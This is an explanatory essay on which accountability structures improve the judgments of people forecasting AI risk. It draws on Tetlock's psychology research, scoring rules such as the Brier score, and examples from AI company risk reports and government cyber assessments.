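# Which accountability structures improve the judgments of people forecasting AI risk

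## What is accountability, and what is a good forecast of AI risk?

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify a judgment to others, with consequences for one's reputation or rewards. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people reason better when they know they may have to explain their judgments. The same question now applies to forecasts of AI risk, which are estimates of how likely AI systems are to cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, speeding up attacks on computer networks, or acting against the intentions of the people who run them. Everyone who makes these forecasts is accountable to someone, and the forecasts help companies decide whether to release a model and help governments plan.

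More accountability does not always produce better forecasts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose theory has shaped most research on the subject, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that the helpful ones are specialised and take patience to build. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter on the management of intelligence analysts, cites experiments in which people who expected to explain themselves gave probabilities that matched events more closely. It also cites experiments in which such people grew defensive and put more money into projects that were already failing.

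### Who answers to whom, for what, when, and at what price

*An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) reviews the research and adopts a definition based on what a person believes. A person is accountable for a decision if they expect that an audience they care about may evaluate it, and believe that they may have to explain it and that rewards or sanctions depend on the result. The evaluation doesn't have to happen. A risk assessor who assumes that nobody reads the appendix is unaccountable for it under this definition, even if a regulator later reads it line by line. Accountability also differs from responsibility, which a person can feel without an outside audience.

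Tetlock and Mellers describe accountability as a question of who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Four variables matter most for forecasting, including when the forecaster learns that they must answer for their judgment.

A forecaster may be accountable to colleagues, superiors or strangers. These audiences differ in status and in how well they tolerate dissent, but the forecaster's main concern is whether the audience's opinion is known. A forecaster who knows it can take the easy course and conform, moving their stated view towards the audience's, which isn't possible when that opinion is unknown.

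Accountability structures also differ in what is evaluated. Under process accountability, an evaluator looks at how the forecaster reached the judgment, regardless of the result. Under outcome accountability, the evaluator looks at whether the judgment proved accurate, regardless of the reasoning. Under hybrid accountability, the evaluator looks at both.

The effect of accountability depends on whether forecasters learn about it before or after they take a position. Forecasters who know early that they will be questioned can look for objections before anyone raises them, which psychologists call pre-emptive self-criticism. Those who find out after taking a position tend to gather reasons to support it, which is called defensive bolstering. Tetlock told Government Executive that accountability helps when forecasters learn of it early and must answer to an audience they respect but whose views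 they don't know.

Consequences range from a colleague's mild disapproval to the loss of a job. Tetlock and Mellers add that a change in any of the four variables may alter how analysts think, or only what they are willing to say. Someone reading the finished forecast usually cannot tell which has happened.

### Three groups of forecasters

Risk assessors at AI companies judge how dangerous their employer's own models are. Anthropic publishes its assessors' conclusions in a risk report, which argues for a stated level of risk. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". By September, it had raised its rating for this kind of risk, which it now classed under misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the risk as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to Anthropic's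 greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Several groups see that judgment. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what follows for the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role, receive it afterwards, and the public gets a redacted version. Outside reviewers may see a fuller text. One of them, the evaluation group METR, examined a different part of the August 2026 report, on AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

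It helps that Anthropic's assessors know well before they write that others will examine their reasoning. But the report covers models that the company has already put into use, so its leaders have taken a position before the writing starts.

Government advisers forecast for ministers and officials. In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient up to 2027. Pat McFadden, a cabinet minister, launched the assessment at the NCSC's conference. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, an earlier NCSC forecast, describes the purpose of the centre's assessment staff as providing independent judgments that inform policy. The staff therefore answer to people who already have policies and whose opinions an attentive adviser can often guess.

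Public forecasters are accountable to readers, graded by a scoring rule, or both. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, is accountable to subscribers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the misalignment risk of its newest model was still "low", but rejected the company's finding that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Nobody at Anthropic had to approve either opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, members enter probabilities on questions with a closing date, and a formula scores their forecasts once the answer is known.

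### What makes a forecast good

A forecast of "low" risk is hard to score, because two assessors could both agree to it while one believed the risk was one in a thousand and the other one in twenty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August grades its claims with phrases such as "very unlikely", "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", and a reader has to guess where one ends and the next begins. The overall rating also mixes an estimate of the risk with the company's doubt about that estimate. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the individual claims add up to a "very low" risk, which the company then raised to "low" because it was unsure of its own analysis. The British government's NCSC partly addresses the problem of vague wording by using a common yardstick that ties each phrase, such as "almost certainly", to a range of likelihoods.

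Good numerical forecasts have two qualities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so of the events they give a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have one without the other. For example, someone who knows that a fifth of the events in a set will happen can give each one a 20% chance and be perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen.

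The Brier score takes in both. For a single event it is

(q − outcome)²

where q is the reported probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions one takes the average.

Suppose four people forecast the same 100 events, of which 20 happen. Three of them sort the events into the same two groups, 20 that look likely (16 happen) and 80 that look unlikely (4 happen), and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

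| Forecaster | Reported probabilities | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the average every time | 20% for all 100 | Yes | 0.160 |
| Sorts, and reports the true frequencies | 80% and 5% | Yes | 0.070 |
| Sorts, and exaggerates | 100% and 0% | No | 0.080 |
| Sorts, and hedges | 40% and 30% | No | 0.152 |

The hedger knows as much as the best forecaster in the table but scores hardly better than the one who knows only the average. This is a concern for accountability because a nervous employee might well choose vague, middling numbers.

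The penalty for exaggeration looks small here because of the scoring formula. *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, describes the main alternative, the log score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what occurred. The exaggerator gave a 0% chance to four events that happened, and the log score gives each of those errors an infinite penalty. According to *Scoring Rules*, all of Metaculus's scores are log scores of some type.

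### Why honesty is the best policy, on average

Both formulas are proper scoring rules: a forecaster expects the best score by reporting the probability they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Say that a person believes the probability is p and reports q. They expect the event to happen with probability p, which would cost them (1 − q)², and not to happen with probability 1 − p, which would cost q². The expected score is therefore

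p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when q equals p and grows with the square of the gap between them, so overstating a risk carries the same penalty as understating it by the same amount. The second term, p(1 − p), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no choice of q can change it.

Suppose an assessor believes there is a 10% chance of a serious incident within a year, but their manager would like to hear 2%. An honest report has an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, where lower is better. Reporting 2% adds (0.02 − 0.10)² = 0.0064, for a total of 0.0964, so the honest report scores only slightly better. The proof also assumes that the assessor cares only about the score, and a manager's goodwill could easily matter more to them than a difference of 0.0064.

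If no incident occurs, the honest assessor scores 0.01 and the one who said 2% scores 0.0004. If an incident occurs, they score 0.81 and 0.9604. By the honest assessor's own estimate, the shaded forecast will therefore score better nine times in ten. Over ten independent questions of this kind, there is still a 35% chance that none of the events happens and the shaded forecasts score better overall. The expected gap between the two assessors' scores reaches twice its standard error, the usual rough test for telling skill from luck, only after about 225 such questions.

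Brier scores from different studies may not be directly comparable. Some studies use a two-sided version, which adds the squared error on "it happens" to the squared error on "it does not happen". For a yes-or-no question these two errors are equal, so every score doubles. A score of 0.81 becomes 1.62, and always saying 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Doubling doesn't change how forecasters rank, but a 0.2 on the two-sided version is equivalent to a 0.1 on the one-sided version.

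Even on a single scale, Brier scores are hard to interpret because their units are squared probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* converts them to a Brier Index by subtracting the square root of the one-sided score from 1 and expressing the result as a percentage. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and always forecasting 50% scores 50%. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, score 70.6% on the institute's test, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.086.

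### Why AI risk is a hard case

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) introduces scoring with an example from the mathematics department at York, where for years everyone has submitted probabilities of a win, a draw or a loss for each match in football tournaments. Dozens of results arrive within weeks, and nobody disputes them. Few questions about AI risk can be settled as quickly and clearly. In January 2024, the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. That period has ended, but the forecast is still hard to score, because a fair test would compare the number of attacks with the number there would have been without AI, which no one can count.

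Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to judge by outcomes. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.99 if the yearly risk is 1%, and 0.95 if the risk is 5%. Such a year therefore favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.04 to 1, so two assessors can still disagree five-fold after a decade without a catastrophe. The argument for honesty given above also fails for the very worst outcomes, because nobody would be left to keep score. If forecasts are scored only when the disaster has not happened, a forecast of q always scores q², and forecasters minimise their score by reporting zero, whatever they believe.

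Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose that an adviser puts the chance of a major AI-assisted attack at 30%, ministers pay for better defences, and no attack comes. The adviser scores 0.09. A complacent colleague who said 5% scores 0.0025 and looks like the better forecaster, though the first adviser may have been right about the risk before the defences improved. Tetlock and Mellers call this a self-negating prophecy and give the still-disputed example of Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium. Deadlines also make forecasts hard to judge. Tetlock and Mellers ask whether an expert who said in 1988 that the Soviet Union would break up within ten years, but not within five, deserves blame for getting the date wrong or praise for being far closer than the consensus.

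Another defence on their list, "I made the right mistake", will tempt anybody who works on catastrophic risk. The reasoning is that underestimating a deadly threat is so much worse than overestimating it that one ought to inflate the number. By the formula above, an assessor who believes the risk is 5% but reports 20% adds 0.0225 to an expected score of 0.0475, an increase of nearly half. The assessor may think the worse score is justified if it gets a minister's attention, but the minister then has to weigh this risk against others without the assessor's real estimate.

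## How do people think when they expect to justify a judgment?

Tetlock (1985), in *Accountability*, proposed the social contingency model, a theory of when people respond to accountability with conformity, pre-emptive self-criticism or defensive bolstering. Psychologists had mostly studied people making judgments alone in a laboratory. Tetlock suggested also thinking of people as politicians who want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumed that people avoid mental effort where they can, so they look for the easiest response that will satisfy their audience.

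### The social contingency model

A risk assessor at an AI company might have to estimate the chance that a new model would give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

People who know their audience's views and have not yet committed to a position find it easiest to conform, a shortcut that Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. Conforming spares them the work of weighing the arguments and an awkward conversation. Suppose the assessor leans towards 10%, then hears the head of research remark over lunch that the risk is about 2%. The assessor writes down 4%, perhaps without noticing why.

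When people don't know their audience's views, they can't predict its objections, so the easiest way to prepare is to criticise their own reasoning first. Suppose the assessor will have to explain the estimate to a reviewer they have never met. Before settling on a number, the assessor asks whether the tests missed abilities that a more skilful user could draw out of the model, which would make 10% too low. The assessor also asks whether most novices would fail at the laboratory work even with the model's help, which would make 10% too high.

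People who have already taken a position turn to defensive bolstering because changing their minds might make them seem to lack conviction. Suppose an assessor signed a report last month that put the risk at 2%, and a new test then goes badly. With a board meeting coming up, they list reasons why the test was unrealistic and never ask what number they would give if they were starting afresh. Tetlock cites an experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

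Tetlock accepted that real situations combine these conditions and that people combine different responses to them. Someone facing an unfamiliar audience might guess its opinion and shift their view slightly towards that guess, while also looking for flaws in their own argument.

### The 1989 experiment

In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three responses in one experiment. They asked 325 students about affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the death penalty.

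There were four groups of students. One group had no audience, and the experimenters promised them that researchers at another institution would analyse their anonymous answers. The other three groups expected to explain and justify their opinions to another student in a taped conversation. One of these groups knew nothing about the partner's views, one heard that the partner was consistently liberal, and one heard that the partner was consistently conservative.

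The experimenters also varied the order of the tasks. Half of the students spent five minutes listing their thoughts on each issue and then marked their opinions on scales running from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good. The other half marked their opinions first. All the students with an audience knew about it before they did either task, so the experiment varied whether they listed their thoughts before or after taking a stand, not when they learned about the audience.

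Trained scorers rated the listed thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, a measure of how many sides of an issue a person sees and how well the person connects them. One student who scored 1 called capital punishment barbaric and couldn't understand why anybody disagreed. A student who scored 3 felt that some crimes demand the death penalty but worried about executing the innocent, and did not connect the two thoughts. A student who scored 5 traced the disagreement to the different viewpoints of victims and criminals, then supported execution only for especially vicious crimes where guilt was beyond doubt. No student scored 7, which requires explaining how several considerations trade off against each other.

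The table shows the average complexity of the students' thoughts and the average of their opinions. Opinions were also scored from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
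| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among students who listed their thoughts first, those facing an unknown audience wrote the most complex thoughts, as the theory implies. They scored about half a point higher than students with no audience. The difference was statistically clear and appeared on every issue except tuition, where the trend was weaker. But it was modest on a scale where a score of 3 requires recognising two sides of a question, and even the most self-critical group averaged only 2.

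A second measure fits the theory less well. Tetlock and colleagues calculated how consistently each student's thoughts favored one side, on an index where 1 means complete consistency. Students with no audience averaged 0.82 and those with an unknown audience averaged 0.75, but the thoughts of those expecting a conservative partner were just as mixed, at 0.74. Most of the students were liberal, so preparing for a conservative probably made them think of arguments they would otherwise have left out.

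Among students who took a stand first, having an audience made their thoughts simpler. Those with an unknown audience averaged 1.39 for complexity, compared with 1.64 for those with no audience. The thoughts of students who took a stand first also matched their opinions more closely, with a correlation of about 0.75, compared with about 0.6 among students who thought first. Students with no audience wrote equally complex thoughts in either order, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected taking a stand to simplify people's thinking even in private, since people like to justify their choices to themselves.

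Students given the same warning about an unknown partner showed the most complex thinking in the experiment if they had not yet marked their opinions, and some of the simplest if they had. Early notice of a review may therefore not be enough. An assessor who gives a manager a provisional number in the first week and studies the evidence afterwards may defend that number, even though they knew from the beginning that a reviewer would question it.

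Conformity also depended on whether students thought or took a stand first. Students who thought first gave more liberal opinions to a liberal partner (5.49, against 4.80 with no audience) and more conservative ones to a conservative partner (4.37). Those with an unknown audience stayed at 4.68, so they did not simply move to the middle of the scale. Among students who took a stand first, a known audience made no reliable difference.

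This surprised the researchers, because if conformity is a quick, automatic shortcut, it should appear whether or not people have had time to reflect. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the students had used the time to imagine their partner's view and had adopted some of it. The lists of thoughts support this explanation. Students preparing for a liberal partner wrote down 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, those with no audience 0.78, and those preparing for a conservative 0.93. When the researchers adjusted statistically for the listed thoughts, the audience's effect shrank but did not disappear. Time to reflect therefore doesn't prevent conformity if people spend it thinking of arguments for their manager's view.

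Students with an audience felt more nervous and embarrassed than those without one, but they also said they were having more fun.

### When an audience helps

Ten years later, Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on a wide range of judgments and choices. They found that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn early that they will have to justify their judgments and don't know the audience's views, and when the audience wants accuracy, is interested in how they reach their judgments, knows the subject reasonably well and has a legitimate reason for asking.

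The 1989 experiment shows why the audience's views should be unknown and why people should not yet have an opinion to defend. Keeping views hidden is hard in an organisation, where staff learn what their superiors think from meetings, promotions and public statements. In the 1985 chapter, Tetlock singled out the political scientist Alexander George's "multiple advocacy" as worth studying. In this arrangement, advocates from different parts of an organisation argue in a structured and balanced debate, while the top leaders keep their opinions to themselves.

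The audience has to want accuracy, because people prepare to give it whatever it rewards. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, asked staff from several advertising agencies to take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. An AI company's assessor might face similar pressure if the people reading the estimate mainly want to know whether the product can launch on time.

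People also have more reason to check their reasoning when their listeners know the subject. A confident tone and some technical vocabulary may satisfy listeners who can't follow the argument, so someone preparing to meet them does better to rehearse the delivery than to check the reasoning. But an assessor whose listener might know about a flaw in a test has a reason to find it first.

Asking people how they reached a judgment seems to help by making the evaluation less frightening. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes the usual explanation, which is that people feel less stress and think less rigidly when they know a defensible method will protect them even if events turn out badly. Questions about method also direct people's attention to the steps of the judgment, whereas a demand to be right gives them no guidance on how to reach the right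 answer.

But Patil and colleagues doubt that this benefit carries over to organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they had to choose one they could defend to anybody. Organisations usually have official procedures, and staff can conform to a procedure as easily as to an evaluator's opinion, even when the procedure is poor. For example, an assessor might fill in every box of a template that omits the most likely way of misusing the model.

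The audience needs a legitimate reason to ask for a justification. Beck, in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, quotes Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people who think an audience has no such reason, and sense that it wants to influence their beliefs, may assert their views more vigorously or disengage from the task. A company assessor who sees an outside reviewer as a campaigner might do either. The wording of a request may matter too. Patil and colleagues contrast telling people to justify or defend their views with inviting them to "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They think such small signals could have large effects, though researchers have not fully investigated them.

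Accountability can't supply knowledge that a person lacks, even when the audience is well chosen. An assessor who doesn't know how often novices fail at laboratory work won't learn it by expecting a review. Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, distinguish cases where accountability reduces bias from those where it has no effect or makes matters worse.

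### Different thoughts or different words?

All of these findings rest on what people wrote or said, so accountability might have changed only how they presented themselves. Some of the conformity probably was self-presentation. In the 1989 experiment, the students knew that their partner would see the opinions they marked, and the thoughts they listed did not fully explain why those opinions shifted. Tetlock described to Beck what psychologists call elastic-band shifts, in which people move their views towards an audience's and return to their original views once the audience has gone. Other people shift without realising it and may not shift back.

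There is better evidence that self-criticism is real thinking. The experimenters promised the students that their lists of thoughts, unlike their opinions, would be confidential and untraceable. Students who expected to talk with an unknown partner still wrote more complex lists. They may have doubted the promise or used the lists to rehearse for the conversation, but they had little reason to try to impress a reader who couldn't identify them.

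The timing of the warning also matters. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people a stranger's answers to 16 items from a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict other answers. People who knew before reading the answers that they would have to justify their predictions formed more complex impressions of the stranger, but people who found out afterwards did not. Both groups expected to justify themselves by the time they responded, so either could have put on a show of balance. The early warning must therefore have changed how people took in the evidence.

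Accountability can also improve memory, which is difficult to fake. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes an experiment with 85 judges and other legal professionals in the Netherlands. They read 18 pieces of evidence about a chief executive suspected of mismanagement, half of it incriminating, and could not take notes. Those who expected to explain their judgment face to face to colleagues and professors recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer errors, but they didn't combine the evidence into a connected argument any more often than the others. In two earlier versions, with students and professional regulators, some participants missed the notice that others would assess their judgments, and the notice had no measurable effect. A line about possible review in a staff handbook could easily go unnoticed and have no effect too.

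Lerner and Tetlock suggest treating thought as an internalised dialogue, which blurs the line between thinking and speaking. A person who silently answers an imagined critic is both preparing what to say and working through the problem. The distinction still matters to anyone using a forecast. If a nervous assessor privately believes 10% but reports 4%, an anonymous second estimate might recover the missing six points, but it wouldn't if the assessor has come to believe 4%.

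### From opinions to probabilities

The scorers in the 1989 experiment rated the complexity of the students' thoughts, not their accuracy. They ignored content and looked only at structure, so a muddled argument that recognised several viewpoints could outscore a simple argument that was correct. Later events could not show whether a student was right to call the death penalty unfair, whereas they can count for or against a forecaster's estimate of 10%.

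A balanced list of considerations could mislead a forecaster. Someone who finds four reasons why a disaster might happen and four why it might not could drift towards 50%, even if one of the reasons against is strong enough to justify a forecast of 1%. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people were more easily distracted by information of little use. Separate experiments have tested whether justification makes probabilities more accurate, and some attempts to replicate their results have failed.

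The reliance on student participants is another reason for caution. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska et al., 2019) reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. It found that accountability had many benefits for individual decisions, but warned that the results do not always transfer to public bodies. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used students, according to figures that *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* takes from the review. The effects were consistently larger among students than professionals.

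Each student in the 1989 experiment had at most one audience, and had known about it for only a few minutes. An AI company's assessor may have a manager with obvious views, an outside reviewer whose views are unclear, and a published estimate from last year with their name on it. By Tetlock's theory, the manager's known opinion encourages conformity, the reviewer encourages self-criticism, and the old estimate encourages bolstering. The experiment can't show which of these effects would be strongest when all three are present.

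## Does having to justify a forecast make it more accurate?

The best evidence that having to justify a forecast makes it more accurate comes from Tetlock and Kim's personality experiment, because they could check each prediction against the strangers' actual answers to the other 16 questionnaire items. People who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate than those who found out afterwards or answered anonymously, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

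Justification also helped people judge the recent past. In Mero and Motowidlo (1995), *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, 247 students watched videos of four imaginary employees and rated their work. The experimenters knew the correct ratings because they had chosen how many good and bad episodes to show for each employee. Students who had to justify their ratings to the experimenter in writing were more accurate. But they had already seen the performance they were rating, whereas a forecaster has to extrapolate from the evidence.

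*The role of complex thought in clinical prediction* (Ruscio, 2000) tested 112 people on clinical predictions, a category that includes predicting whether a patient will become violent. Accountability brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy in some versions of the task, but it was unrelated to accuracy itself. Accuracy did vary with people's "need for cognition", which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking.

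In their National Academies chapter, Tetlock and Mellers cite Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) alongside Tetlock and Kim as evidence that accountability improves calibration. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates ran two experiments on people accountable for how they reached their judgments. Calibration improved in one and discrimination in the other, but overall accuracy improved in neither. The size of these benefits is hard to compare with other results because the paper lacks the necessary averages and standard deviations. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022), a statistical summary of later experiments, could not include it for that reason.

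### Less confidence or better knowledge?

A forecaster can become better calibrated without learning anything about the events. If an overconfident forecaster's 90% forecasts come true only 75% of the time, the expected Brier score for those forecasts is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.9² = 0.21. If the forecaster worries about having to defend such bold numbers and lowers them all to 80%, the expected score improves to 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.19. The forecaster is still no better at telling which of these events will happen, because they all still get the same forecast.

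The table compares this change with what the forecaster could gain from knowing more. In the last row, new evidence lets the forecaster split the events into two equal groups, one where 95% happen and one where 55% happen.

| Forecasts | Expected Brier score | Better discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for every event | 0.2100 | – |
| 80% for every event | 0.1900 | No |
| 75% for every event | 0.1875 | No |
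| 95% for half, 55% for the other half | 0.1475 | Yes |

Perfect calibration alone cannot lower the score below 0.1875. Better knowledge improves the score much more and is also more useful to a company or minister deciding which risks to deal with first.

Lower confidence helps only people who were overconfident. If the 90% forecasts had come true 90% of the time, cutting them to 80% would have worsened the expected score from 0.09 to 0.10. For forecasts of unlikely events, becoming less sure usually means reporting a higher probability. An assessor who raises a forecast from 2% to 10% after hearing about a review improves the expected score only if such events happen more than 6% of the time.

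A manager could also correct overconfidence without asking for justification. If a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true 75% of the time, the manager can read "90%" as 75%. This requires a long record of scored forecasts, which few AI risk forecasters have.

Two experiments in Berlin and Basel show that having to justify estimates can make people less confident without improving their judgment. In the first, 144 people learned to use the legs, antennae, wings and spots of imaginary bugs to estimate how poisonous the bugs were. They made 250 estimates and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also had to explain 20 randomly chosen estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them.

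The researchers expected these explanations to make people weigh the bugs' features one by one. They thought this would reduce accuracy in the first experiment, where the features combined by multiplication and people did better by remembering similar bugs. They thought it would improve accuracy in the second, with 110 people, where the features added up and could be weighed separately. Neither effect appeared, and people did not change their strategies. They only felt slightly less sure of an estimate just after explaining it. People who gave better explanations were no more accurate.

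Everyone in these experiments earned money for accuracy and saw the correct answer every time, so they already had good reason to think carefully. An AI company's assessor may wait years to find out whether an estimate was right, or may never find out, so having to justify it might make more difference.

Accountability can also raise confidence. In *Do the Right Thing*, the experiment with advertising staff, those who had to justify their predictions became more confident in them, whether or not they were accurate. Brown links accountability among such staff to "policy bolstering", in which people favour the style of decision-making their colleagues approve of. Research staff, for instance, tend to trust numbers, while creative staff tend to trust personal judgment. Similarly, an engineer who expects to answer to other engineers might become more confident in a forecast because it is based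 on a benchmark, even if the benchmark is a poor guide to the risk.

### How extra effort can mislead

Accountability can do more harm when it leads people to use evidence they should ignore. In *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) studied how irrelevant details weaken the predictions people make from good evidence. They asked 160 students to predict the grade average of a student who studied either 31 or 3 hours a week. Students who felt they had no useful information were to predict the university's average, about 3.0.

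Some students learned only how many hours Robert studied. Others also read that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, called himself cheerful, and had never dated one person for longer than two months. In a separate test, at least 80% of respondents had rated each of these details worthless for predicting grades. A third group received extra evidence that agreed with the study hours, such as Robert's enjoyment of his courses, and a fourth received evidence that contradicted them. About half of the students expected a taped interview about how people use information, and the experimenters promised the rest anonymity.

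The students also judged how likely a therapy patient was to have abused a child, on a scale from 1 to 11 with a midpoint of 6. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0 for grades and from 6 for abuse, so a larger number means a bolder prediction.

| Evidence | Grades, anonymous | Grades, accountable | Abuse, anonymous | Abuse, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
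| Useful plus irrelevant | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Extra evidence that agrees | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Evidence that conflicts | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Irrelevant details made anonymous students' grade predictions about 45% less bold and accountable students' 82% less bold. On the abuse question, the reductions were 38% for anonymous students and 82% for accountable students, which means the accountable students had almost stopped using the relevant evidence on both questions.

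The other rows of the table count against the explanation that accountable students were simply too nervous to commit themselves. Given only useful evidence, they were no more cautious than anonymous students, and they made bolder predictions when further evidence agreed with the useful evidence. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability made the students use more of the information but did not make them better at telling which parts were useful.

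The students' notes show how this happened. One accountable student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another decided a cheerful person was probably superficial. A third thought playing sports suggested plenty of energy and therefore good grades. People who expect to be questioned about the evidence don't want to admit they ignored half of it, so they look for meaning in every detail. Each extra detail also makes Robert seem less like a typical hard worker or a typical idler, so predictions move towards the average.

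But the students may have had good reason to take the details seriously. In conversation, people assume that what others tell them is relevant, and Tetlock and Boettger acknowledged that the students might have assumed the same of what the experimenters told them. The accountable students had even more reason to do so, since they expected an interview about the types of information people use. The instructions did say that some of the information might not be useful. Still, a forecaster whose manager hands over a thick file might also reasonably assume that the manager considers it all important.

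The experiment also did not measure accuracy. Tetlock and Boettger compared predictions made with and without the irrelevant details, but had no real grades to check them against. If the students had overestimated how much study hours affect grades, the irrelevant details could have moved their predictions closer to the truth by accident. The experiment does show that accountable people changed their predictions more than unaccountable people did in response to facts that others considered worthless.

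Professionals may be less vulnerable to this effect of accountability. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (2006) reports that auditors in earlier experiments also underreacted to good evidence mixed with irrelevant material, but accountability did not increase this underreaction. Auditors' work is regularly reviewed, so an experimenter's warning might add little to the pressure they already feel.

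Having to justify a forecast could lead AI risk assessors to give weight to irrelevant evidence. Suppose the best evidence on whether a model could help a novice make a weapon is a single trial in a real laboratory, but the assessor's file also contains forty pages on the model's exam results, languages and tone of voice. An assessor preparing for a hostile interview might treat all of it as significant and give a vaguer estimate than the trial supports. Writing down a number based on the trial before reading the rest would protect against this, but it would also give the assessor a position to defend. It may be safer for someone else to remove the irrelevant pages first, or for the reviewer to tell the assessor they can leave evidence out if they explain why.

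Tetlock and Mellers, in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), warn that people who are held accountable can be more easily taken in by plausible but wrong arguments, and may avoid an option just because its odds are unclear. Both are serious problems for people forecasting AI risk, because many arguments about it sound plausible and the odds are rarely clear.

### Results that other researchers could not repeat

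One of the best-known findings on accountability did not replicate in the only recorded attempt. In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported that people put less money into a losing course of action when they were accountable for how they made the decision, and tended to put in more when they were accountable for the result. Tetlock and Mellers cite this experiment when they warn that accountability can deepen people's commitment to failing projects.

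FORRT, a research network that keeps an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and records it as failed. The team kept their materials and procedure as close to the original as they could and found neither effect, then found neither again with more participants and stronger pressure to justify decisions. The failed replication doesn't refute Staw's earlier experiment with Frederick Fox, on decision-makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board, because that experiment used a different design. But it weakens the case that accountability for results makes people keep putting money into failing investments.

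Some of the same researchers got a similar result for loss aversion, the tendency to avoid a loss even when that means giving up a larger gain. Ferdinand Vieider had reported in 2009 that accountability reduces it. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) first tried to find out which kind of accountability was responsible, but neither kind had an effect in two experiments. They then repeated Vieider's experiment as closely as possible with almost twice as many participants, and accountability again made no difference. A Bayesian test, which can measure evidence for "no effect" as well as against it, gave substantial support for no effect.

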